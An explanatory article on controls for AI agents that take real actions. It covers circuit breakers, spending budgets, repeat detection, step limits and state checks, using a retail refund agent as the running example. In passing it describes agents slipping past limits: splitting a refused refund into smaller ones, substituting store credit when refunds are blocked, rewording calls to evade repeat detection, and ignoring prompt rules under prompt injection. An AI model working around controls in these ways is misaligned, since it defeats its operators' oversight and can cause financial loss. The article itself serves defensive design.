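# Circuit breakers, velocity monitoring and state checks for AI agents that take actions

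## Agents that act, and the layer that can refuse their actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies now let agents issue refunds, move money, change customer records and deploy software. An agent can repeat a mistake many times before a person checks its work.

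Circuit breakers, budgets, velocity monitoring and state checks are controls on what an agent does. A circuit breaker blocks a class of actions that keeps failing. A budget caps the total an agent may spend or do, and velocity monitoring watches how fast it acts. A state check compares what the agent believes with the authoritative record, meaning the system whose data decides what is true, such as a payment ledger. All of them belong to a control layer: software outside the model that every action must pass, and that can allow, delay or refuse it. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of a 2024 method of training models to interrupt their own harmful output, which is a different thing.)

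### The loop and the tool call

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents its agent loop in five steps. The model receives a prompt, its standing instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation history. It responds with text, tool call requests, or both. The surrounding software runs the tools and returns the results to the model. The cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and the software then returns the final text and the cost. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a similar design for its Copilot agent, in which each pass is one call to the model and includes the full history. Anthropic's loop runs until the model finishes unless someone sets a limit.

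A tool call is a structured request from the agent to outside software, such as "refund order 81 by $40", with the tool's name and arguments in fields that an ordinary program can read. The model only writes the request, and other software has to execute it. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that because the model cannot act on the outside world directly, the controls belong at the point where a request becomes an action.

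More and more of these requests change something. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read, reason or act. The tools were built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which services offer tools to agents. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimates use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area of potentially high-stakes actions.

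For example, a retailer might have a refund agent that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and replies to the customer. The agent makes 400 refunds a day averaging $45, or about $18,000 in total, and no single refund may exceed $200.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the path

The retailer can write "never refund more than $200" into the agent's instructions, or it can have software reject any refund call above that amount. The two usually produce the same result. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the first a "Pretty Please" request, because it guides the model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The model may misapply the rule, or a customer's message may contain text that persuades the model to ignore it, an attack known as prompt injection. The rule can also be lost when a conversation grows too long, because Anthropic's software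 replaces older messages with a summary that may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate that checks each of an agent's calls against rules compiled from a written policy. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. With the policy only in the prompt, 188 of the agent's 611 state-changing calls in the retail tasks (30.8%) broke the policy clauses that the experimenters had encoded for scoring. With the gate, 40 of 582 did (6.9%). In the airline tasks the rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, though the starting rate is 36.8% under a more lenient reading of one clause about customer confirmation. Some violations remained with the gate, which can enforce only the rules that someone has managed to encode.

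The agent in those runs was an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Limited evidence suggests that stronger models don't always follow the prompt either. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran OpenAI's gpt-5.2, since superseded, on the airline tasks, and their gates still refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Task success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates in place. The study ran only five trials per task, and its results have not been replicated.

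When a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as a message. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. For example, an agent whose $300 refund is refused might reasonably try two refunds of $150.

### Where the layer can sit

The retailer has four places to put a check between the model and the money, and each has a different view.

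The layer nearest the model is the agent framework, the program that runs the loop. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets developers attach a "hook", their own code, which runs before a tool call and receives the tool's name and arguments. A check here can follow a whole session step by step, so it is well placed to detect an agent that is repeating actions without making progress. It has much less information about other sessions. If the retailer runs ten copies of the refund agent, each copy's hooks have data on only a tenth of the refunds, unless they share a data store.

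A gateway is a separate service between agents and their tools. AWS sells one that it describes as evaluating every action that passes through it, at a boundary outside the agent's code. A gateway can monitor calls from many agents at once, read the user's identity from a signed token that the model cannot alter, and leave forbidden tools off the list the agent receives. It cannot check calls that bypass it. An agent with a web browser and the right password, for example, could reach the payment site directly. A check outside the model can still use context. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) runs entirely outside the agent and tracks messages, tool calls, results and which of them came from which.

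The next layer is the tool server, the code that implements "refund", which can check the order database just before it acts. Reddy and colleagues compare two cancellation tools. The one in the retail tasks checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it is not, while the one in the airline tasks cancels any reservation that exists, whatever the fare rules. Gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already did the checking. AWS grants that checks inside tools are more robust than prompts, but objects that they become hard to audit when spread across many services. The objection is fair, though AWS has a commercial interest in making it because it sells a gateway.

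The last layer is the payment service itself. It holds the ledger and handles refunds from agents, staff and the website, and an agent cannot bypass it. But it receives only an amount and an account, without the complaint that led to the refund, and it cannot distinguish the agent's refunds from a human clerk's unless the agent has its own credentials. If another company runs the service, the retailer may not be able to change its rules.

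### Three failures that a limit on each call misses

The first is an agent that keeps retrying an action that fails. Suppose the payment service starts returning errors. The loop passes each error to the model, the model tries again with a slightly different request, and nothing in the loop stops it. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* lists loose retry settings as a common mistake because they let an agent repeat an operation and amplify the original problem. AWS recommends few retries, increasing waits between them, and a quarantine path for work that still fails.

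An agent can also do too much too fast, even when every call succeeds. The retailer's agent normally issues 400 refunds a day, or one every 3.6 minutes on average. If a fault makes it issue one every two seconds, it will issue 1,800 in an hour. At $45 each, that is $81,000, or four and a half normal days of refunds. Neither the $200 limit nor a circuit breaker would stop them, because each refund is under the limit and there are no errors to count.

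The third failure is an agent that acts on false information. Suppose the agent looks up order 81 at 10:00 and finds no refund. A clerk refunds the order by phone at 10:02, and the agent refunds it again at 10:03. The agent's refund is a single $40 call at a normal pace, and only the ledger shows that it is a duplicate. False information can also come from the customer, when the agent accepts an unverified claim as fact. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. In Reddy and colleagues' airline runs with gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

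Practitioners already propose to treat these failures together. In Senior Executive's *How to Prevent Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), Vivek Kumkar of AWS recommends circuit breakers that enforce step, budget and API limits, plus checks of state before irreversible actions. This is expert opinion, with no test behind it, and it stretches "circuit breaker" to cover budgets. The two are better kept apart, because they remember different things:

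| Control | Question | Memory | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each call (a simple policy gate) | Does the policy allow this call? | None | A refund of $240 against a limit of $200 | Refuse the call |
| Circuit breaker | Does this kind of call keep failing? | Recent successes and failures, per tool or per repeated step | A set pattern of failure, such as five errors in a row | Block that class of calls, then test before allowing them again |
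| Budget | Is there enough left for this call? | A running total for the task or period, including amounts set aside for calls in progress | The next call would take the total past the cap | Refuse the call, or ask a person for a higher cap |
| Velocity monitoring | Is the agent acting too fast, or unusually fast? | Times and amounts of actions in a moving window | The count or sum in the window passes a threshold | Delay, hold for review or block |
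| State check | Is what the agent believes still true? | What the agent read, for comparison with a fresh read of the authoritative record | The two disagree | Refuse the call and return the current facts |

All of these act on calls. A kill switch, which halts the agent altogether, is a cruder instrument.

The need for memory also makes these controls harder to build than a plain limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets one named user issue refunds below $500. Cedar, the language the rule is written in, deliberately leaves out loops and stateful operations to keep decisions fast and let software analyse the rules mathematically, so the rule cannot add up the day's refunds by itself. It would treat two $150 refunds on one order as separate, valid refunds unless another program tracked the total and passed it in.

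### When the control itself breaks

Sometimes a budget check can't approve or reject a refund because the database that stores the running total is down or the check takes too long. A control that fails closed blocks the action when this happens, while one that fails open allows it.

Security engineers mostly treat failing open as a defect. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces it to the wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. The nearest official term for the opposite is NIST's *fail secure*, which the US standards agency's glossary uses for a system that stops without losing its secure state, even if the failure still does some damage.

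Failing closed is cheaper for the refund agent. An hour's outage delays about 17 refunds, worth $750, and the customers get their money later. If the control fails open while the agent is running away at one refund every two seconds, the same hour costs $81,000. An outage and a runaway agent are more likely to coincide than it might seem, because the agent may have caused the outage by overloading the counter. A retailer could sensibly let order lookups continue during an outage.

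Many tools fail open by default. Reddy and colleagues built their gates to allow a call if the gate crashed, to avoid adding false refusals, which is a fine choice in a benchmark. In Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, a hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2, and any other error code lets execution continue. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, so a bug that crashed the retailer's refund check would have let the refund through. The current hooks have a similar gap: if a hook depends on an MCP server that is not connected, Anthropic's software records an error and continues. Developers who use Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can block the action when a callback fails, but they have to choose that option explicitly.

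### Which actions need these controls

Not every tool call needs all these safeguards. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in September 2025, offers three criteria: the stakes of an action, its reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", or roughly what its tools and design allow it to do. Under these criteria, drafting a biography or scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, while access to sensitive personal or financial data is high-stakes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages count as irreversible. An agent that picks and chains its own tools or keeps a memory across sessions needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed workflow.

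Reversibility is harder to judge than that list suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an action: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refund usually fails the second condition once the money is in the customer's account. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes and put 115 in the least recoverable one. These labels are drafts. When Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 of the tools again, only 75 ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher. A company would do better to classify its own tools than to rely on someone else's list.

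By these criteria, the agent's refund tool needs every control in the table. The stakes of one $45 refund are low, but they rise with the number of refunds, which can't be seen from any single call. The email tool needs at least a velocity limit, because a sent message can't be taken back. The lookup tool needs controls too, because an agent that reads ten thousand customers' records in an afternoon is a serious problem even if it changes nothing.

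The third criterion can undo the rest, because a gateway covers everything the agent does only while the agent is limited to those narrow tools. If it also has a browser or a command line, the retailer has to assume that some actions will reach the payment service by a path that no hook or gateway covers. Partnership on AI recommends layered controls because no single control catches every failure, but warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself and can overwhelm its operators with alerts. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar argues that this expense is hard to avoid because constraints cover only the failures that somebody predicted.

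## Circuit breakers for failing tools and repeating agents

Programmers used circuit breakers long before there were AI agents. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularizing the pattern. A program that calls another program over a network may get an error or wait until a time limit expires. If many callers wait on a service that doesn't respond, they can run out of critical resources and fail too, spreading the failure from system to system. To prevent this, the breaker wraps the call and, after too many failures, returns an error immediately.

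### Closed, open and half-open

The names come from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed. A closed breaker lets calls through, and an open one blocks them. After a waiting period called the cooldown, an open breaker becomes half-open and lets one test call through. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again for another cooldown.

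```
before each call:
    if OPEN and the cooldown has not passed: refuse the call
    if OPEN and the cooldown has passed:     become HALF-OPEN
    if HALF-OPEN and a test is in progress:  refuse the call
    otherwise: make the call

after each call:
    if it failed:
        record the time
        if HALF-OPEN, or failures in window >= threshold:
            become OPEN and start the cooldown
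    if it succeeded and the breaker is HALF-OPEN:
        become CLOSED and clear the failures
```

The window keeps old failures from adding up. The breaker in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set interval, so an occasional error doesn't trip it. It closes only after several successful calls in a row, a stricter condition than in the pseudocode above. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a breaker for groups of coding agents that share one connection to a model provider. It opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, waits 10 seconds and sends one test request.

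Suppose the payment service goes down for an hour and the refund agent retries every two seconds. Without a breaker, it makes 1,800 calls. With a breaker that opens after five failures and then tests the service once a minute, there are five calls in the first eight seconds and 59 tests in the rest of the hour. That is 64 calls in total, 96% fewer. The drawback is that refunds may wait up to a minute after the service recovers, until the next test.

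The same settings may not work when calls are less frequent. If the agent doesn't retry and handles a new refund every 3.6 minutes, five failures take more than 14 minutes to accumulate, so a breaker with a one-minute window never opens. HiveMind's rule needs ten failures, which would take over half an hour. For a tool with so little traffic, the retailer would do better to count the last few calls, regardless of when they happened.

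A breaker limits the load on a broken service, but it doesn't get the work done. That depends more on retries. HiveMind waits before retry number *k* for

d(k) = min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + a random amount between 0 and d_base),

so the wait roughly doubles each time up to a maximum. The random part, called jitter, keeps many agents from retrying at the same moment. Agyemang and colleagues expected that a limit on simultaneous requests would be enough by itself. In their simulation of 11 agents it left 81.8% of them failing, and automatic retry turned out to be the most important part of the system.

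A breaker can also block only retries and let every first attempt through. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports this suggestion from readers in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022). In the retailer's outage, this would allow about 17 calls an hour, one for each new refund, and the first success would show that the service was back.

### What agents do when a tool fails

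When a tool fails, an agent chooses what to do next, whereas an ordinary program retries as its programmer specified. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied these choices by placing software between agents and their tools to inject faults. To get a realistic mix of faults, they used a model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. They then did 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: a direct connection, the software in place but inactive, and the software injecting faults.

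Faults reduced the average task-completion score, which another model assigned, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still finished, but with worse answers. Part of the loss was unavoidable because about 91% of the faults were permanent, and no agent can get live data from a tool that never works. The scoring also penalized honesty. One agent received zero after it told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered another approach. The drop is better evidence of how much the tasks depended on tools than of how badly the agents behaved.

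What the agents did after a failed call is more useful for designing a breaker. They called a different tool 57% of the time, stopped using tools 22% of the time and retried the same tool 21% of the time. One framework, which plans a batch of calls in each round, made most of the calls and switched tools especially often. Agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's toolkit were more likely to stop. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent. It typically guessed that it had made a formatting mistake, then tried a small variation or a similar tool. In one run, the agent wrote that it could stop because all three of its tools had denied access, but it kept trying.

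The study tested two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the larger one did not cope better with faults. It kept no greater share of its normal score, and it finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The gap in completion rates may be chance (95% confidence interval -0.2 to 9.3 points), and the score comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model. Both models come from one family and are far from the strongest available in late 2026, so the study can't show how frontier models behave. It does give developers a reason not to assume that a bigger model will handle broken tools.

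The choice of framework may matter more. LangChain agents lost less of their score than agents built on other frameworks, but the evidence is borderline, and the frameworks also differed in how many faults their agents encountered. Iannillo and colleagues call the effect suggestive.

### Which failures should count

The pseudocode above hides a hard question in the words "if it failed". For an agent's tools, the breaker needs a rule for each kind of result:

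| Result | Count against the tool? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Service error or timeout | Yes | The service may be down |
| Success code with an unusable result | Yes | The tool isn't doing its job |
| Rate limit | Separately | The service works, but this caller must wait |
| Invalid request | No, count against the agent | The agent supplied bad arguments |
| Refusal by policy | No, count against the agent | The gate worked as intended |

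The status code alone can't settle the matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes compound operations in which only some of the steps take effect. The service may still return HTTP 200, the standard code for success, or may raise no error at all. In the fault mix that Iannillo and colleagues derived from bug reports, 71% of faults were explicit errors and 10% were delays or hangs. The other 19% returned bad content as if nothing were wrong. A format check would catch the values of the wrong type, which make up about 4 of those 19 points. The remaining 15% would look normal to a breaker. (Bug reports over-represent persistent faults, so these are not rates in operation.)

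For refunds, the check could require every successful response to include a refund number and the amount requested. A separate state check compares that response with the ledger. A timeout counts as a failure of the service, but the refund may have gone through, so a retry could pay the customer twice.

Counting policy refusals as failures causes the opposite error. Suppose a customer insists on a $300 refund, the agent requests it five times and the gate refuses each time. If those refusals trip the breaker, it blocks refunds for every customer even though the payment service is working. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer, avoids this by giving permitted, deferred and denied actions separate states. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for agents that run on small models, similarly never retries authentication failures, model refusals or invalid requests. Five refusals in a row are still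 a warning sign, because the agent may be stuck or the customer may be manipulating it. It is sensible to pause that conversation while keeping the refund tool available to other customers.

An agent can also get around a breaker by switching tools. If the refund tool and a store-credit tool both depend on the payment service, an agent can get four errors from each without tripping either breaker. A single breaker for the payment service would open after the fifth error. And if a breaker blocks refunds but not store credit, the agent may give the customer credit instead, which the retailer may not want. The refusal message can include an instruction to explain the delay and wait, but the agent may not follow it, so the control layer has to block the substitutes too.

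### Per tool, per agent or per customer

If each of the retailer's ten copies of the refund agent has its own breaker, each breaker opens only after five failures of its own and then runs its own tests, so the hour-long outage produces 640 calls instead of the roughly 64 that a shared breaker would allow. Separate breakers are even less effective when tasks are short. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, the median run under faults made only two tool calls, so a five-failure breaker that reset with every run would rarely open. The failure count has to persist between runs, which usually means keeping it in a gateway or a shared data store.

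A shared count lets one caller's problems affect everyone else. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a gateway through which many customers use the same AI models. When one customer exceeded its own quota, the gateway refused the request without contacting the model service, yet it could record the refusal as a failure of that service. It then sent other customers' requests elsewhere, although the service was healthy. After a genuine rate-limit error, the gateway could also keep blocking requests to the service for longer than the shortage lasted.

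Their remedy is to have the gateway mark its own quota refusals, so that they never count against the service, and keep separate rate-limit records for each customer. Outages and other real faults still go into a shared record. In five paired runs, the gateway rerouted 54 of the other customer's 60 requests after the service had recovered when rate-limit records were shared, and none when they were separate. Separate records also led to more wasted attempts, because customers no longer got a warning from each other when a shared quota had run out.

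The retailer can have the same trouble without an attacker. Suppose order 81 was paid with a card whose account has since closed, so its refund fails every time. Five retries on that order would open a shared breaker and block everyone's refunds. A separate breaker for each order would stop those retries, and the shared breaker could be set to open only after failures on at least three different orders.

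Even then, a service may be only partly broken. *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough* quotes Brooker's objection that circuit breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". The page's example is a database split by name, in which the part holding A to H is overloaded. A breaker that opens for the whole database also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy, whose parts work well. EffGen avoids some of this by giving each provider its own breaker. But a narrower breaker receives fewer calls, so it takes longer to open. If one card company handles a tenth of the retailer's refunds, its breaker would need more than two hours to reach five failures at the normal pace.

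### Half-open as reduced autonomy

A test call to a web page is harmless, but a test refund moves real money. A test refund may be acceptable after an outage, since the retailer owes the customer the refund anyway. It's a worse idea if the breaker opened because refunds were going out with the wrong amounts.

When an agent's breaker is half-open, the agent can draft actions for a person to execute. The refund agent still reads the complaint, looks up the order and prepares the refund, but a clerk checks and sends it. *Faramesh* supports this with a deferred state, in which an action waits for an outside signal such as an approval. The control layer then evaluates the action again, because the policy or state may have changed if the clerk took an hour to respond. One bad draft opens the breaker again, while a run of, say, ten drafts that need no correction closes it and lets the agent resume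 sending refunds itself.

This also solves a problem that the original pattern didn't have. An outage can end during a cooldown, but an agent with a faulty instruction will make the same mistake after any wait. Drafts give the retailer evidence about the agent as well as the payment service. Reviewing them is manageable here, since 17 refunds an hour at two minutes each take 34 minutes of a clerk's time. It would be much harder for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, and a hurried clerk may approve drafts without reading them. Reducing the agent's autonomy is only analogous to the software pattern, and its benefit hasn't been measured. If the agent's mistakes aren't confined to one tool, the retailer may have to halt the agent completely.

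### Routing around a failed tool

An open breaker leaves the customer waiting, so a developer may want to provide another way to finish the task. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, uses ordinary software instead of the model to choose the route in routine cases. The software keeps a map of the tools, with a weight on each connection, and finds the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the software sets the weight of its connections to infinity and recalculates. In the refund example, the normal route goes through the payment company Stripe and then email, with a total weight of 4. If both fail, the software uses Razorpay, another payment company, and then text message, with a total weight of 6. It consults the model only when no route is left.

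Bholani compared the router with two alternatives in 19 scenarios. The router handled all 19 correctly with 9 calls to the model. An agent that reasoned about every step also handled all 19, but needed 123 calls. A fixed workflow with hand-written fallbacks handled 16 and skipped a step in the other three without reporting an error. In one of these, the customer got a refund but no notice of it. The tools were simulated and the model's answers were scripted, so the experiment tested the routing logic, not performance with real services. Bholani also proposes connecting the router to circuit breakers, but did not test that.

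Rerouting a message is fairly safe, but rerouting a refund from Stripe to Razorpay could refund the customer twice, because Stripe may have completed the refund before the connection failed. The retailer should allow automatic rerouting of refunds only when it is certain that the first refund didn't happen.

The alternative tool also needs spare capacity and its own breaker. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model providers, found that switching under heavy load could cause a storm of retries against the backup provider's rate limit. The alternative tool must also satisfy the same rules as the original. Gao and colleagues point out that a fallback can send a customer's request outside the region where the customer allows processing.

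### Detecting a repeating agent

A breaker that counts failures won't stop an agent that keeps repeating a successful call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that has a separate detector for this. The detector uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from text. The same text always produces the same hash, and in practice any change produces a different one. OpenDev hashes the name and arguments of each tool call and keeps the last 20 hashes.

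If any hash appears three times, OpenDev adds a warning to the conversation and skips the tools for that turn. If the agent makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it or break the loop. The paper's pseudocode goes straight to the pause. Bui added the detector after seeing agents repeat identical calls, such as reading a file that didn't exist. OpenDev pauses because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt in execution.

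Because it counts repeats within a window, the detector catches loops that a count of consecutive repeats would miss. For example, an agent that alternates between looking up order 81 and trying to refund it never makes the same call twice in a row, but each call soon appears three times among the last 20. The detector catches any exact cycle of up to nine different calls. In a cycle of ten, a call's third appearance comes 20 calls after its first, which has by then left the window.

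Small changes defeat this check, however. If the refund tool has a free-text field for the reason, "item damaged" and "damaged item" produce different hashes for the same refund. This is a serious weakness if agents usually respond to errors with slight variations, as they did in the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined. The retailer can hash only the fields that determine the effect, such as the order number and the type of action, but then three legitimate partial refunds on one order look like a loop. The retailer has to decide which mistake is less harmful. For refunds, a pause that a clerk can clear in a minute probably does less harm than a duplicate payment.

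The opposite error is to flag calls that should repeat. An agent waiting for a bank transfer may check its status every minute and get "pending" each time. A coding agent runs the same tests with the same arguments after every edit, even though the program has changed. Including the result in the hash helps with the tests if their output changes, but not with the transfer. For status checks, a minimum interval and a deadline make more sense than a limit on repeats. Better still, the tool can wait and return when the transfer is complete, so the agent doesn't need to check again.

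The control layer could also measure progress by comparing the refund case before and after each step, and stop the agent after, say, five steps that add no new fact, refund or reply. This catches repeated calls even when the agent rewords them. It is harder to build because someone has to define progress for every kind of task. It can also miss an agent that makes useless changes, such as adding another note to the file, and it may stop a difficult investigation that needs many searches before it finds anything. Progress checks therefore suit narrow work like refunds better than open-ended research.

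### Step limits and the loops they miss

A step limit avoids these judgments by stopping the agent after a fixed number of rounds. LangGraph, the framework underneath LangChain's agents, has a default limit of 25 "supersteps". Each call to the model and each round of tools uses one, so the limit allows about 12 full cycles. Iannillo and colleagues chose their own limits for the other two frameworks in their study, 40 rounds for one and 40 turns for the other.

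A step limit's weakness is that it must be high enough for the hardest legitimate task. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest chain was 12 consecutive retries, in a run with 22 tool calls. The highest token use among the 38 runs was 107,849 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A repeat detector could have intervened much earlier, at least where the arguments stayed the same. A step limit also treats a $5 refund and a $200 refund as equal, which is one reason agents also need spending caps.

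A program can also run forever despite having a step limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-SCAN, a tool for finding these infinite agentic loops (IALs). It reads source code without running it and maps which calls can lead to which others, including connections that exist only inside a framework. It then looks for cycles that can keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to the agent's history, and checks whether a firm limit covers the entire path of each cycle.

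A step limit can fail if the count starts over each time the agent restarts. Suppose the retailer caps the refund agent at 25 steps, then adds a program that checks the agent's reply and restarts the agent whenever the reply is unsatisfactory. After 40 restarts, the agent has taken up to 1,000 steps without exceeding its limit. The outer program needs its own limit, or it and the agent need to share one count.

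Hou and colleagues found real projects whose loops have no firm limit. In a virtual assistant from Nvidia's collection of sample applications, the code calls the model again whenever the model returns an empty answer. Each retry adds a message asking for real output, so the conversation keeps growing. In another project, the loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, so it may never end.

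The researchers ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 repositories. It reported 74 possible failures, and their manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were missing limits on retries (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and turns in conversations between agents (14). In all six false alarms, the code had an effective limit that was hard to recognize, such as a counter outside the loop.

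The share of all agents with this flaw could differ from 0.7%, because the sample contains only public Python projects on GitHub that use one of eight frameworks and have at least one star. It excludes companies' private systems. IAL-SCAN also misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found seven more when they reviewed the extra alerts from two other AI-based methods. IAL-SCAN's final filter uses a language model, and repeated runs on the same candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The tool isn't designed to detect agents that get stuck for reasons that don't show in the code, such as an agent that keeps rewording a useless search.

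Other features of the method raise the count. A failure counts as confirmed if the code allows an endless loop, even if no one saw one happen, and in many of these programs the model will usually stop by itself. A retailer can learn more about its own risk by making the refund tool fail in a test environment and counting how many calls the agent makes before something stops it.

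## Budgets that cap total spending

A budget limits the total cost of an agent's actions, unlike a step limit, which counts them. An agent spends money in two ways, and a cap on one barely limits the other. The model's provider charges for every token the model reads or writes, and the agent's tools pay out money, such as the retailer's refunds.

Suppose the refund agent spends 10 cents on model use per case. A normal day then costs $40 for the model and $18,000 in refunds. If the retailer caps only the model spending, at $60 a day, a runaway agent can still handle 600 cases and refund $27,000. In other cases, the model bill is the main loss. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until their developers received a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget, and nobody was monitoring the cost.

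The retailer therefore needs separate budgets, such as $100 a day for the model and $25,000 a day for refunds. It could also cap the total refunded on each order at $200, so that the agent can't split a refused refund into smaller ones. These caps limit the size of a loss but not its speed, and at one refund every two seconds, the agent would use up the $25,000 in under 19 minutes.

### Sixty-three reported overruns

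*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents overspending, from 21 agent frameworks and dated 2023 to 2026. The reports concern the cost of running the agents, not payments the agents made. Khan searched the public issue trackers of projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, using terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates, each with a quotation from the original discussion, and counts 63 of them as confirmed incidents. In most of the other 47, maintainers acknowledge that their framework lacks a budget feature or users ask for one.

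A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, classified the reports and agreed with Khan on 89% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That is good agreement, but it applies to labels such as "unfixed bug" and "feature request". The figure of 63 comes from a separate, coarser grouping, so the score doesn't directly support it. The two raters agreed much less about what caused each overrun (kappa 0.44). Retry loops are the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries, but another rater might count them differently.

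The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and the catalogue has no count of agents that ran without trouble. It also doesn't include companies' private systems. Khan also checked 20 popular projects, chosen without looking for cost complaints, and found possible cases in 12, though only one person classified them. The evidence does establish that overspending recurs in unrelated projects.

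Most of the known losses are small. The largest in the catalogue is about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Khan notes that no overrun in the catalogue was caught before a user had paid for it, but a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include any that were caught earlier.

### Reserve, execute, settle

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost of each call after it finishes and stop the agent when the total passes the cap. By then the agent has already overspent. Ye and Tan report a test in which an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it.

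The control layer can add a $45 refund to the total before sending it, because the request includes the amount. A model call is harder to count in advance because its cost depends on how much the model writes, which isn't known until the call ends. The control layer has to set aside the most the call could cost, then correct the figure afterwards.

```
reserve (as one indivisible step):
    worst = the most this call could cost
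    if settled + reserved + worst > cap: refuse the call
    reserved = reserved + worst

execute:
    send the call

settle:
    if the call took effect:
        reserved = reserved - worst
        settled  = settled + actual cost
    if the call certainly had no effect and no cost:
        reserved = reserved - worst
    if the outcome is unknown:
        leave the reservation in place
```

Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The agent is about to send 6,000 tokens and allow an answer of up to 2,000. The control layer reserves 1.8 cents for the input and 3 cents for the longest possible answer, or 4.8 cents in total. If the model writes only 400 tokens, the call costs 2.4 cents and the control layer returns the other 2.4 cents to the budget.

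Khan compared this method with five existing controls, using a retry loop from a real bug report and a cap of 2 cents. Three of the controls limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked dollars but checked them after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's system, which reserves part of the budget before each call, never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, so they were little more than one test repeated. Khan's system also never exceeded its cap in 160 runs with two models and varying randomness, which are a better test.

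The 2-cent cap makes the difference look larger than it would be in practice. A dollar counter that checks after each call lets one extra call through. On a $100 budget, that call may cost a few cents, which the retailer could easily tolerate. The error becomes serious when many agents each make an extra call at once.

### Ten agents sharing one budget

Suppose ten sub-agents share a $10 budget, of which they have spent $8. Each wants to make a call costing $1.50. If all ten check the budget at the same moment, each calculates that its call would bring the total to $9.50 and goes ahead. Together they spend another $15, bringing the total to $23. This error, which programmers call a race condition, occurs because every agent can check the total before any of them updates it.

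An atomic reservation closes the gap by checking the total and updating it in one indivisible step. The first sub-agent to reserve raises the total to $9.50. The second would raise it to $11, so the control layer refuses that call and the remaining eight.

Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check and change the total. Without one, all three calls went through in each of 30 runs, spending 69 units per run. With a lock and a reservation before each call, none of the 30 runs overspent, and neither did any run of three other careful versions. The experiment shows how the fault works, not how often it happens. With a budget of 69 units, the version without a lock would have stayed within it by luck.

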